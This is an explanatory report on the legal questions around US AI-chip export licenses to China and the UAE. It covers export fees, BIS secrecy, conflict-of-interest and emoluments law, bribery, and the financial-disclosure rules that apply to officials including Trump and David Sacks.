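### Who could sue

The companies that pay are the obvious plaintiffs, but they have little reason to sue. If Nvidia won, the government could stop granting the export licenses.

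Dong argues that many others could sue, including Chinese chip makers that compete with Nvidia, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and AI companies whose Chinese rivals get better chips. American customers could complain of shortages if Nvidia diverts production to China. Each plaintiff would argue that the licenses caused the harm and that the government would not have granted them without the payment. ECRA's limits on court review might not stop such a case, because courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency violated a clear and specific prohibition.

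The weak point in a lawsuit by Nvidia's competitors is the remedy, because a court that strikes down the payment does not necessarily cancel the license. If the license survived, Nvidia would sell the same chips to China and keep all the money, leaving its competitors worse off than before. The competitors would have to convince the judge that the government would withdraw the licenses without the payment. Their best evidence is Trump's remarks about wanting to be paid.

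State governments could challenge the payment rather than the licenses, because the payment reduces their tax revenue. If Nvidia pays $600 million in tariffs, its taxable profit falls by up to that amount. A state that taxes a tenth of the company's profit at 9 percent would lose up to $5.4 million. But the administration would reply that the state gained revenue, because without the deal there would have been no sales to tax. Whether the state lost money depends on whether the court compares the deal with licenses granted without payment or with no licenses at all.

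In the only known lawsuit, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on January 14, 2026, the day Trump signed the tariff proclamation. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that they want records of Nvidia's agreements to pay the Commerce Department and allege possible conflicts of interest. They have not asked the court to cancel anything, but the records could show what Nvidia promised and to whom, which no regulation shows.

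Because Nvidia stopped its shipments in November, a plaintiff would also have a harder time showing that future harm is imminent. The legal questions may stay unresolved until sales resume or another company makes a similar deal.

Congress could settle the statutory questions. One House bill would require congressional approval for each license to export certain chips to China and other countries of concern. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would require a certification to Congress 30 days before BIS grants such a license. But Congress can't authorize an export tax, because the Export Clause binds Congress too.

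### Whether an investment pledge is a fee

Since no court has interpreted the fee ban, its application to the UAE's matching investment depends on ordinary meaning and analogy.

A fee is normally money that someone pays to the government and does not get back. An Emirati fund that puts $4 billion into an Ohio data center still owns its share of the data center, and the government receives only ordinary taxes. The pledge also comes from a foreign state, while the license applicant is usually an exporter such as Nvidia or a cloud company such as Oracle. ECRA also expressly allows conditions on licenses, which often cost money to meet. A BIS requirement that a buyer hire guards, for example, is not called a fee.

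On the other side, the fee ban covers any "other authorization or other request" as well as licenses, so BIS could not avoid it by approving buyers through a list. A required investment can also cost the investor money. In the earlier example, the match cost a Gulf fund $800 per chip each year. If BIS made applicants buy government bonds at below-market interest, most people would recognize the lost interest as a charge, and a forced investment with poor returns has the same effect on the investor. Unlike the guards, the data center also does not make the export safer.

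The argument that a pledge is not a fee seems the stronger one, as long as the investor chooses the project and keeps the profits. It would be weaker if officials steered the money into a fund they controlled or took a share of the returns. For similar reasons, a pledge is hard to describe as an export tax. A $9 million payment to the Treasury is therefore much harder to defend legally than a demand for billions of dollars in investment. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could decide how far officials may weigh potential government revenue or ownership stakes in companies when making export decisions.

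A pledge must still serve ECRA's purposes, but courts seldom review whether it does. How well this limit works therefore depends mostly on how officials apply it and whether others can see them applying it.

Import policy shows that the government can state an investment bargain precisely. Under an agreement with Taiwan announced in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building chip factories in the United States may import chips equal to up to 2.5 times the factories' planned capacity free of Section 232 tariffs, according to Pillsbury. The limit falls to 1.5 times once the factories are finished. A competitor, a journalist or a member of Congress can check whether a company has kept to such a ratio, but no comparable ratio has been published for the UAE's matching commitment.

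### What the UAE rule left off the record

The July 2026 rule that gave approved buyers in the UAE license-free access to chips shows how little BIS has to put in writing. Most agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, but ECRA exempts BIS from this. The public could first read the UAE rule at 11:15 a.m. on July 10, the day it took effect. The exemption makes sense for a new restriction, because a public proposal would give buyers months to stock up. The need for secrecy is less clear when the government is about to relax a control.

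BIS also issued the rule as "not significant" under Executive Order 12866. The order counts a rule as significant if, among other things, it may affect the economy by $100 million a year or raises novel policy issues. Significant rules go to the White House's regulatory review office, a step that other rules normally skip. The worldwide draft rule of early 2026 appeared on that office's website before publication, which gave reporters and allied governments an early warning. The "not significant" label is surprising because a single order of 100,000 chips under the rule could be worth $4 billion. BIS did not explain the label in the Federal Register.

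The next gap is in how companies join the list of approved buyers. They ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which is ordinarily a letter explaining how the rules apply to something a company plans to do. In the UAE, it has become a way to get access to chips. BIS promises to judge each request case by case, but it has published no minimum standard and no weights for its criteria. If the commerce secretary approves a request, BIS tells the company within five days and begins adding it to the list, which makes its name public, but BIS does not have to publish anything if he refuses.

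BIS does not have to explain its approvals to the public. ECRA requires it to tell applicants why it denied them, but has no similar requirement for approvals. This protects exporters from arbitrary refusals but does little to expose favoritism, because a favored company gets an approval. BIS also did not explain in the rule why it chose eight particular American companies. The reason may be simple, such as that they already had projects in the UAE, but outsiders have to guess.

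BIS described the license-free access as consistent with the "May 2025 U.S.-UAE Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework", but it neither quoted the framework nor said where to read it. Neither government appears to have published a fuller text than the Commerce Department's short statement of that month. There may be no fuller text, and the rest of the framework may consist of understandings between officials. In that case, even someone with access to the files could not check a decision against the framework.

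The president must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before changing the export regulations, and must explain the "intent and rationale" of the change. This requirement is in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement*, beside the exemption from public comment. A notice should therefore exist for the UAE rule, though it does not have to be public. It could show whether officials justified the change to Congress by citing security, the war with Iran or investment.

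### Who can see the license files

Under section 4820(h), ECRA requires BIS to withhold license applications, licenses, decisions and related information from the public, as well as requests for advisory opinions and the answers to them. BIS must also withhold evidence from investigations, including the one into Megaspeed. All of this is exempt from freedom of information requests, and BIS can release it only if the commerce secretary considers the release to be in the national interest.

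There are good commercial reasons to keep license applications confidential. An application can reveal who a company's customers are, how much they are buying, at what price, and what they plan to build. A competitor could use that to undercut the sale. Companies might also tell BIS less about a doubtful customer if they expected the customer to read it. There is a much weaker case for withholding the fact that BIS approved a sale two years ago, or the reasons an official gave.

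The exception also lets the secretary choose what the public learns. In the autumn of 2025, for example, the Commerce Department announced the number of chips for G42 and Humain but not the value of the earlier licenses for American companies in the UAE. Both choices may have been reasonable, but the secretary heads the department whose conduct the files would show.

Congress has much better access, because nothing in the section permits BIS to withhold information from it or from the Government Accountability Office. A committee with jurisdiction over the subject can get any of the information if its chairman or senior minority member requests it, without a vote or subpoena. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and Gregory Meeks, who holds the same position on House Foreign Affairs, can therefore request the G42 files. Most of the fifteen House Democrats who wrote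 to the inspector general about the UAE licenses can't do so on their own authority.

Members can't disclose confidential material from the files unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest, so a senior minority member can read a damaging document but be unable to quote it. That will change on House committees in January 2027, when Democrats will have the votes to release what they find. The section also sets no deadline for BIS to respond and no penalty for stalling, so a determined administration could still force a committee to use a subpoena or go to court.

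Even full cooperation would leave gaps in what Congress could learn. A license file contains what the exporter submitted and what the departments recommended. If officials settled the investment terms in a separate negotiation, the file might show only that a decision changed. There will also be few new license files to request for approved buyers in the UAE. Exporters must still keep records and report their shipments to the government's export database, so Congress could learn how many chips went to G42 after July 2026. But it would find no applications for those chips, and no recommendations from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy on whether to allow the exports.

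## Which conflict-of-interest rules bind the people who decide

A BIS licensing officer who owns $20,000 of Nvidia stock generally commits a federal crime by working on an Nvidia license application without written permission. The president can own any amount of the same stock while setting global chip policy. The rules for political appointees, part-time advisers, envoys and relatives fall between these extremes and differ for each group.

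### What the criminal statute forbids

The U.S. Congress passed the main conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, in 1962. It covers officers and employees of the executive branch. To convict one of them, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- the official took part "personally and substantially", which includes recommending, advising and investigating as well as deciding;
- the work concerned a "particular matter", such as an application, a contract or an accusation;
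- the official had a financial interest in that matter and knew it.

The interests of an official's spouse, minor child, business partner and prospective employer count as the official's own, as do those of any organization the official works for or helps to run. The interests of adult children, parents and siblings do not count.

An official who owns Nvidia stock breaks the law by deciding Nvidia's application, whether they approve or reject it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the official meant to be corrupt or made a bad decision. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation was willful.

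A license application is clearly a particular matter. Ethics regulations extend the term to rules aimed at a small, identifiable group, so the July 2026 rule for the UAE, which names ten companies, almost certainly qualifies. A general debate about whether America should sell more technology abroad does not qualify. The May 2025 framework between the US and the UAE is harder to classify because its published text names no company that would receive chips.

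### Recusal, sale and waiver

The simplest way to comply is recusal, which means staying out of the matter. A licensing officer can hand the file to a colleague. But a commerce secretary with a large stake in Nvidia would have to stay out of much of the department's work on chips, and his own subordinates would take over.

An official can also sell the asset. Full-time officials who must sell can often postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Congress excluded part-time advisers from this tax relief, so selling can cost them much more.

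The Office of Government Ethics' *5 CFR Part 2640* exempts small holdings of securities and diversified mutual funds of any size. For a matter involving a particular company, the limit has long been $15,000 of its publicly traded stock. If Nvidia makes up 8 percent of a diversified index fund, an officer with $200,000 in the fund indirectly holds $16,000 of Nvidia stock but can still handle the company's license applications. That seems reasonable, since one license will barely change the value of the whole fund.

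The last option is a waiver. The official must disclose the interest to whoever is responsible for the appointment and receive a written finding in advance that the interest is "not so substantial" as to affect the official's integrity. For White House advisers, the president has delegated the power to grant waivers to the White House counsel, who also works for the president. Anyone can request a copy of a waiver, though the government may black out parts of it.

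### Career staff and political appointees

Career staff learn of these rules before they start. When the Office of Government Ethics inspected the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), it checked whether written job offers warned recruits that the criminal conflict-of-interest statutes would apply to them, according to its *OSTP Inspection Report*.

Conflict-of-interest rules work well for career staff because someone else can nearly always take over a case from an employee with a conflict. The rules protect the public less if career staff do not make the decision. In their February 2026 letter about the UAE licenses, House Oversight Democrats and their colleagues asked whether career staff or political appointees made the final decision.

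The same statute covers political appointees such as Lutnick and Kessler, and those who need Senate confirmation also sign an ethics agreement. In one agreement on file with the Office of Government Ethics, an appointee promised to stay out of any matter with a "direct and predictable effect" on their financial interests unless granted a waiver. The appointee also promised to attend an ethics briefing within 15 days of appointment and to certify compliance within 90 days of confirmation.

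Section 208 does not treat an adult child's financial interests as the official's own, which matters for Lutnick, whose family controls Cantor Fitzgerald. To the extent that his adult children own the firm, he can legally make decisions that affect it. That would change if a minor child had a share, or if Cantor still owed him money that depended on its results. He could therefore have divested enough to comply with section 208 and still be making decisions that enrich his children.

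A separate conduct rule partly fills this gap. An official should normally step aside if a close relative is a party to the matter or represents a party, and a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality. The agency can allow the official to take part anyway. An official can be fired for breaking this rule, but breaking it is not a crime.

### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, was a special government employee. Congress created this category for temporary staff expected to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They can keep taking private pay for time they spend on government work (letter released by Senator Warren's office, 2025). Sacks remained a general partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. Section 208 still applied to him and, because he was a general partner, also covered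 Craft's investments.

The White House gave David Sacks a conflict-of-interest waiver for cryptocurrency on March 5, 2025. By then, Sacks and his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his own, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The White House said his remaining stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets and found them "not so substantial" as to affect his integrity.

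If Sacks's investments were worth $1 billion (an invented figure), 3.8 percent of them would be $38 million. A licensing officer needs permission for any interest above $15,000. The White House can fairly reply that the test is whether an interest would sway this particular person, and that a billionaire cares less about a given sum. But Warren pointed out that the public could not check the percentage, because Sacks's financial disclosure was confidential.

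The waiver was also limited to "particular matters of general applicability" (quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*), meaning rules for the industry as a whole. The ethics office's guidance, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, notes that officials often combine a waiver for broad policy with recusal from matters that involve a specific company. In chip policy, an adviser with such a waiver could help write a worldwide export rule but could not work on one portfolio company's license.

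A second memo, on AI, appeared online in June 2025. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in large AI companies, including xAI and Meta. He and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (The Public's Radio).

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". Her comparison is a little too strong, because a waiver covers only interests that the official has fully disclosed and does not protect against a bribery charge.

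Sacks replied that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments, and that serving had cost him a lot of money. This is plausible, especially as part-time advisers cannot postpone the tax on such sales. His claim that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and concluded that he had no conflicts is weaker. According to Warren's letter, the White House wrote in the crypto waiver that it had consulted the ethics office but made the decision itself. The White House also acknowledged that he could affect the value of his investments, which is why he needed a waiver. Trump had fired the ethics office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver.

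While in the job, Sacks defended the chip sales to the UAE. The count of 400 investments does not show how much he stood to gain from those sales. Sending more chips to G42 would have no predictable effect on a start-up that sells AI software to dentists, but it might on a company that builds data centers. Judging the AI waiver would require sorting the investments by how chip policy affects them.

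### How long Sacks served, and what he does now

Warren and seven other members of Congress also doubted that Sacks was really a temporary employee. They calculated that he would have reached 130 days on July 25, 2025, if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House told reporters that it counted only the days he did the job, but no public record lists those days.

On March 26, 2026, Sacks said he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. He had not served the 130 days consecutively, according to the Daily Signal. The 130-day limit applies to each 365-day period, so he could lawfully have worked somewhat more than that over his 14 months. If he worked only 130 days, he averaged about two a week, which is few for someone who helped write executive orders.

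Sacks then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and he still led it in November 2026, according to *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026). *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) describes its members as volunteers from outside the federal government. *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (The White House, 2026) lists Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Lisa Su, who runs AMD, among the original members.

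The council can only make recommendations, but section 208 covers advice too. If its members are special government employees, as members of such committees usually are, Su would normally need an exemption or a waiver to advise on a rule about AMD's chips. The waiver for committee members has a looser test, requiring that the need for the person's services outweigh the potential conflict. A chip executive with a fortune in company stock could meet that test. It is unclear whether Sacks or any other member has received this type of waiver.

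In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar to coordinate AI policy (Duster 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Clayton's intelligence post requires Senate confirmation, so he had to file a public financial disclosure and cannot take private pay for his government work. On paper, he faces stricter rules than Sacks did.

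### Envoys, informal advisers and relatives

Section 208 covers an envoy with a government appointment, paid or unpaid, but not someone who only advises the president as a friend. In 1977 the Justice Department advised that an informal adviser became a government employee once he started running meetings and coordinating officials' work. By that standard, a relative of the president who negotiates for the United States should count as an employee, whatever the White House calls him.

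Section 208 does not fit the allegations about Steve Witkoff and World Liberty well. His son Zach is an adult, so Zach's share does not count as his father's. Even if Steve Witkoff had kept a share, a prosecutor would need to show that sending chips to G42 had a direct and predictable effect on World Liberty, a cryptocurrency company. Section 208 concerns what an official stands to gain from the decision itself, so payments already made are a matter for the bribery laws.

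Relatives without government jobs, such as Eric Trump, have no duty under the conflict-of-interest statute. They can sell a company to anyone, unless the sale is part of a bribe or breaks another law.

### Why the president is outside the statute

Congress wrote in 1989 that "officer" and "employee" in section 208 do not include the president or vice president. The Justice Department had already read the law this way in 1974, when Nelson Rockefeller, heir to an oil fortune, was about to become vice president.

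The usual argument for exempting the president from conflict-of-interest rules is that nobody can replace him when he has to step aside from a decision. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, and a president who recused himself from chip exports would leave the final decision to subordinates he can fire. Recusal might also prevent him from performing his constitutional duties.

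This is a good argument against forced recusal, but it does not rule out requiring a president to sell assets before taking office. Several earlier presidents voluntarily used blind trusts. The exemption means only that a president with a conflict of interest does not commit this crime. When a White House spokesperson says Trump has "no conflicts of interest", that is correct under section 208 but doubtful as a description of his finances.

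### The ban on foreign emoluments

The Constitution bars federal officials from accepting "any present, Emolument, Office, or Title, of any kind whatever" from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without the consent of Congress. In the lawsuits over this clause during Trump's first term, the Justice Department did not dispute that it covers the president, though some scholars do. A second clause bars the president from receiving any emolument from the federal government or a state beyond his salary, so it has little bearing on Emirati money.

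The main dispute is over what counts as an emolument. The Justice Department argued that the word covers only payment for service in an office or a similar job, which would allow ordinary business income. The plaintiffs argued that it covers any profit or advantage. Two federal trial judges adopted the plaintiffs' broader definition, in 2018 and 2019.

Whether the Foreign Emoluments Clause applies also depends on the buyer. The Justice Department has long treated companies and funds that a foreign government controls as part of the foreign state. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, but a firm tied to him is not automatically part of the government. Investigators would have to find out whose money it was and who decided to spend it. His royal title probably doesn't settle the question, since "Prince" in the clause most naturally means a ruler.

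The broad meaning would cover Trump's share of the proceeds from the sale of the World Liberty stake if the buyer acted for the Emirati state. The narrow meaning would probably exclude a sale at a fair price, though any overpayment might still count as a "present". The clause would not cover money that arrived before Trump took office on January 20, 2025, so the second $250 million is easier to challenge than the first.

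Three lawsuits in Trump's first term ended without a final ruling on any of this:

- Competitors in the hotel and restaurant business sued in New York, together with an ethics watchdog. A trial judge dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it.
- Maryland and the District of Columbia sued over Trump's Washington hotel. That case also survived an appeal.
- More than 200 Democratic members of Congress sued because Trump had not asked for their consent. An appeals court held in 2020 that individual members could not sue over an injury to Congress as a whole.

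In January 2021, days after Trump left office, the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the first two cases as moot. It also vacated the appeals rulings in the plaintiffs' favor, so those rulings do not bind later courts.

In their January 2026 staff report, House Oversight Democrats called the first-term hotel payments a "clear violation of the Constitution", but no court has reached that final conclusion. IBTimes UK listed a "foreign emoluments lawsuit" among the subjects of its November 2026 report on the World Liberty stake, which suggests that a new case is under way or in preparation. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

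The midterm elections may help future plaintiffs. In 2020 the appeals court noted that the members who sued were not a majority of either chamber, but from January 2027 the Democratic House could vote to sue as an institution. The administration would reply that one chamber can't sue alone because consent belongs to both chambers together.

### Bribery

Bribery requires an exchange, but it can involve any kind of asset, and the payer need not be foreign. Under section 201 of the criminal code, a federal official may not corruptly seek or accept anything of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The payer is guilty too. The benefit can go to another person, so money for the company of an official's son can be a bribe to the official.

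The illegal gratuity, a lesser offense than bribery, covers a reward for an official act without an agreement beforehand. Unlike bribery, it requires that the official receive the benefit personally. A thank-you payment to the firm of an official's adult child would therefore fall outside both offenses if there was no earlier agreement and the official received no share.

The Supreme Court has made corruption harder to prosecute. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it overturned the conviction of a Virginia governor who had taken about $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman and arranged meetings for him. The Court held that an official act means a decision or action on a specific matter, or pressure on another official to take one. Under that definition, approving an export license is an official act, but inviting a chip executive to dinner is not, even if the executive paid for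 the invitation.

*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned an Indiana mayor who received $13,000 from a truck company after his city bought its trucks. The Court held that the statute used against him, which covers state and local officials, bans bribes but not gratuities given afterward. The ban on gratuities for federal officials still stands, so *Snyder* changes little for BIS. For campaign donations, courts have long required an explicit promise of official action in return, because otherwise much ordinary fundraising would be a crime.

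A president has further protection. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Taking a bribe is not an official act, so a prosecution remains possible in principle. Under the ruling, prosecutors could use public records to show that the president acted, and could present evidence of what he demanded or received. But they could not use testimony or private records from him or his advisers to probe why he acted, and this is usually the evidence that would link the act to the payment. The Justice Department also holds that it cannot indict a sitting president, which leaves impeachment as the remedy while he is in office. Aides, relatives and buyers have no such immunity, though the president can pardon them.

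Two other laws cover bribery of foreign officials. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials for business, and the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of 2023 makes it a crime for a foreign official to demand or take such a bribe. They would apply if a Gulf minister told an American chip maker to invest in his cousin's firm or lose a data center contract. Section 201, not these laws, would apply to an Emirati investor who pays an American official. Trump paused enforcement of the 1977 law in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it that June under narrower guidelines.

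### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose an official is deciding whether a foreign buyer may buy 10,000 chips. In one case, the official owns $40,000 of the chip maker's stock. In another, the buyer purchases a $10 million stake in a firm owned by the official's adult daughter. In a third, the buyer invests $400 million in a data center in Ohio.

| Rule | Official owns chip stock | Daughter's firm takes the buyer's money | Buyer invests in Ohio |
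|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208 | Recuse, sell or get a waiver | Usually does not apply | Does not apply |
| Impartiality rule | Adds little | Official should ask an ethics officer | Does not apply |
| Foreign emoluments clause | Does not apply to dividends from an American company | Applies only if the buyer acts for a foreign state and the official shares in the money | Does not apply |
| Bribery | Stock alone is not a bribe | A crime if the official agreed to be influenced in return | Not a bribe if only the public and the investor benefit |

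If the official is the president, the first two rows do not apply, so he can keep the stock and still make the decision. The payment to his daughter's firm could still be a bribe, but prosecutors would have to wait until he left office and then prove the payment was made in exchange for the decision, without his advisers' testimony about his reasons.

The stock is the least suspicious of the three facts but the easiest to prosecute, because a brokerage statement and a signature on the file could be enough evidence. The $10 million is far more worrying, but a prosecutor would need evidence of an agreement, such as a message or a witness.

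The Ohio investment raises the same questions about fees and export taxes as other public bargains, but no ethics rule forbids it if the official has no private interest in the project. If the official's husband owned the land, and the buyer would build only if the license came through, section 208 would require the official to stay out of the decision.

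## What must be disclosed, by whom and to whom

The conflict-of-interest rules depend on disclosure, because nobody can ask an official to step aside over an investment they don't know about. In the United States, officials report to ethics offices, lobbyists to Congress, agents of foreign governments to the Justice Department, campaigns to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and listed companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress created these duties at different times and for different reasons, and none of them requires a report to BIS.

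### Officials' annual reports

The president, Senate-confirmed appointees and other senior officials must disclose their finances on Form 278e, which anyone can read. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e*, the annual report is due by May 15 and covers the previous calendar year. An agency can extend the deadline twice, by 45 days each time. An official who files more than 30 days late owes a $200 late fee.

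The law on the U.S. Code's *Contents of reports* requires officials to list:

- income of more than about $200, with its source and type;
- investments worth more than $1,000 and most debts above $10,000;
- purchases and sales of securities or real estate above $1,000;
- gifts above a threshold, now $480, with the giver's name.

Officials can report the value of most items in broad bands. The top band for assets is "greater than $50,000,000", so a stake worth $60 million is reported the same way as one worth $6 billion.

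When officials sell something, the law requires them to disclose a description, a date and a value band, but not the buyer's name. For trades in chip access, this is the biggest gap in the disclosure rules. An investor could buy a $500 million stake in an official's company without being named in the official's report, even though the report must name someone who gives the official a $500 watch.

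The disclosure duty covers spouses and dependent children but not adult children, siblings or parents. As a White House envoy, Steve Witkoff filed a public report, which is searchable in ProPublica's *Steven C. Witkoff*. His adult sons, who helped found World Liberty, do not have to file one.

Lower-ranking staff who handle licenses generally file a confidential form that omits asset values. The Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure* explains that the public cannot read it. Part-time advisers often file confidentially too, under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). Privacy is a reasonable concern for thousands of employees, and their ethics officers read the forms. Still, outsiders can check the commerce secretary's investments but not those of the officer who recommends approving an export.

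Enforcement is weak for the most senior officials. JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* (2026) explains that the ethics office can review and certify reports but can't compel corrections. The Justice Department decides whether to seek civil penalties or prosecute, and the president appoints its leaders.

### Trade reports

Officials who file publicly must also report individual trades above $1,000 during the year. They must do so within 30 days of learning of a trade and no later than 45 days after it, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278-T*. Trades in real estate, Treasury bonds and diversified funds are exempt, according to a separate guide to the form.

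Trump has often missed these deadlines. On May 8, he filed an *OGE Form 278-T* (2026) disclosing purchases of Nvidia and AMD shares between January and March. JURIST found more than 3,600 trades in that report, all flagged as reported more than 30 days after he was notified, which is past the deadline. A later report, dated June 25, included trades from April 17, more than two months earlier.

Senator Warren asked whether the SEC should investigate one of the purchases. Trump's accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia stock on January 6, a week before BIS eased its policy on Nvidia's sales to China. If the purchase had been reported on time, the report would have been public by February 20, but it came out in May.

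The purchase is weak evidence of insider trading. Trump had announced the H200 decision in December, so investors already knew the main news. The Trump Organization says outside brokers make all the trades, and notes in the filing such as "discretion exercised" are consistent with that. Trump told reporters, "I purposely never speak to any of the people that run the money." An account that makes 60 trades a day will also, by chance, buy Nvidia shortly before some chip decision.

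Trump's stake in Nvidia is a separate problem because it gains value when Nvidia sells more chips, and he knows about it once he has signed the disclosure form, even if someone else chose the shares. The crypto critic Molly White, in *Trump's $1.4 billion crypto disclosure*, put the stake at between $12.5 million and $58 million.

### What the president's 2026 report revealed

The sale of 49 percent of World Liberty to a firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon shows how an annual report can lag behind a deal. Trump did not have to file a report on taking office, because the U.S. Code's *Persons required to file* exempts someone who has already filed as a candidate. He next reported in June 2025, in the White House's *OGE Form 278e* (2025), which covered 2024. The family's share of World Liberty's holding company was 75 percent at the end of that year, according to a summary by the Center for American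 Progress (2026), a liberal think tank. That figure was out of date when the public saw it, since Eric Trump had reportedly signed the sale contract on January 16, 2025.

The sale belonged in the report for 2025. Trump received a 45-day extension (InvestmentNews, *Trump crypto ventures generated more than $1.2 billion in disclosed proceeds*, 2026), and the ethics office released the report on June 30, 2026. That was 17 months after the sale, five months after The Wall Street Journal revealed it, and ten days before BIS gave G42 license-free access to chips.

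The Center for American Progress's *President Trump's Crypto Income And How We Track It* (2026) reproduces the relevant entries. Trump reported $65,625,000 from selling equity in World Liberty's holding company and $196,875,000 from its stablecoin business, a total of $262.5 million. He described the source of some of the stablecoin money only as "new member(s)".

The numbers match the Journal's account exactly. If a family owns 75 percent of a company and a buyer takes 49 percent, with all owners diluted equally, the family keeps 75 percent of the remaining 51 percent, or 38.25 percent, which is the share Trump reported. Trump's $262.5 million also equals his share of the full $500 million price. The report is therefore strong evidence that the buyer had paid the full price by the end of 2025. But the income entries do not show how much arrived after Trump took office on January 20, which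 matters for the ban on foreign emoluments.

The entries also suggest a new explanation for why MGX chose World Liberty's stablecoin to pay for its Binance stake. Three-quarters of Trump's proceeds came from the stablecoin business, and the family's share of that business is also 38.25 percent. If the buyer was the same Tahnoon-backed firm, it owned nearly half of the business that earned interest on MGX's $2 billion. Tahnoon chairs MGX, so paying in the stablecoin would have sent part of that income to a firm he backed. That is an ordinary commercial motive, although the Trump family would still have profited.

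The Associated Press reported that Trump took in about $1.2 billion from crypto businesses (Condon, 2026), while Reuters, carried by The News (2026), counted more than $1.4 billion. Token sales of $527 million and meme coin income of $636 million add up to $1.16 billion. Adding $262.5 million from the sale of the stake brings the total to just over $1.4 billion, so the AP apparently left out that sale, which is the part most relevant to chips.

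All these figures are revenue, not profit, and they omit money that stayed inside family companies. Trump reported about $584 million from token sales over 2024 and 2025, while Reuters estimated the family's proceeds at about $1.45 billion. His relatives' 30 percent share explains some of the difference, and the Center for American Progress attributes the rest to income the companies had not yet passed on to him.

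No public filing is known to have identified the foreign buyer before the Journal did. World Liberty had put the family's share at 60, then 40, then 38 percent, so an attentive reader could have inferred that somebody was buying in, but not who it was.

World Liberty's application for a planned trust bank later produced more information about the owners. The public part names WLTC Holdings as the sponsor. When the bank regulator approved the application in August 2026, it attached promises by three indirect investors not to seek board seats, including one signed by Eric Trump, Ledger Insights reported. Bank regulators examine who might control a bank, whereas the ethics forms concern what an official owns.

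The White House responded to the 2026 report by denying that Trump or his family had ever had a conflict of interest. The Trump Organization called the report one of the most comprehensive disclosures ever. It has more than 900 pages, by JURIST's count, but most of them list stock trades, and listing more trades would not reveal who the buyer was.

Trump's next annual report is due on May 15, 2027, as Warren noted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). With two extensions, the public might have to wait until August 2027 to learn about money he received in January 2026. Warren asked him to voluntarily disclose his crypto earnings up to July 15, 2026.

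### Lobbying reports

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm must register with Congress if it earns more than $3,500 from a client in a quarter. An organization with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Both have 45 days from when they start lobbying to register, and must then file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Anyone can search these reports online to find the client, the lobbyists, the issues, the agencies the lobbyists contacted, and the approximate cost.

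Lobbying reports do not have to name the officials contacted or give the dates of meetings. They rarely list chief executives as lobbyists, because the definition covers only people who spend at least 20 percent of their working time for a client on lobbying during a three-month period. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could spend an evening persuading the president to change a chip rule, and the company would not have to report the conversation.

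A conversation counts as a lobbying contact only if the official is a member of the White House staff, a political appointee or someone of similar standing, so persuading a career licensing officer doesn't count. The law also exempts contacts with an agency about a proceeding that the agency must by law keep confidential, which seems to include license applications. A lobbyist who presses the commerce secretary to approve one shipment may therefore have nothing to report, though the exemption would not cover the same request to the White House.

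Under similar exemptions, the email from Nvidia's lawyer in the Megaspeed case would probably not appear in any lobbying report, because its recipients were career agents and its subject was a law enforcement inquiry.

Registered lobbyists and their firms also report certain payments twice a year, by July 30 and January 30. These include political donations of $200 or more and money for an entity that a senior executive official established, controls or designated. If a chip maker with its own lobbyists bought a stake in a company the president had founded, it would arguably have to report the date and amount. But clients who hire outside firms don't have this duty, so a foreign fund could easily avoid it by hiring one.

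### Foreign agents

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires anyone who lobbies US officials for a foreign government, or works on its public relations, to register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to do the work. This applies regardless of how much they are paid. The agent must file the contract and then report every six months on payments, political donations and activities, including meetings with officials. These filings are public and often show who met whom and when.

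The exemptions leave out many of the people likely to negotiate over chips:

- Foreign diplomats do not register, and neither do most foreign officials acting in their official roles.
- Agents engaged only in private, nonpolitical trade are exempt, even if a foreign state owns their client.
- Lawyers can represent a foreign client in court or in an enforcement inquiry without registering.
- Lobbyists for foreign companies can usually register under the less demanding lobbying law instead. This exemption is not available if a foreign government is the main beneficiary.

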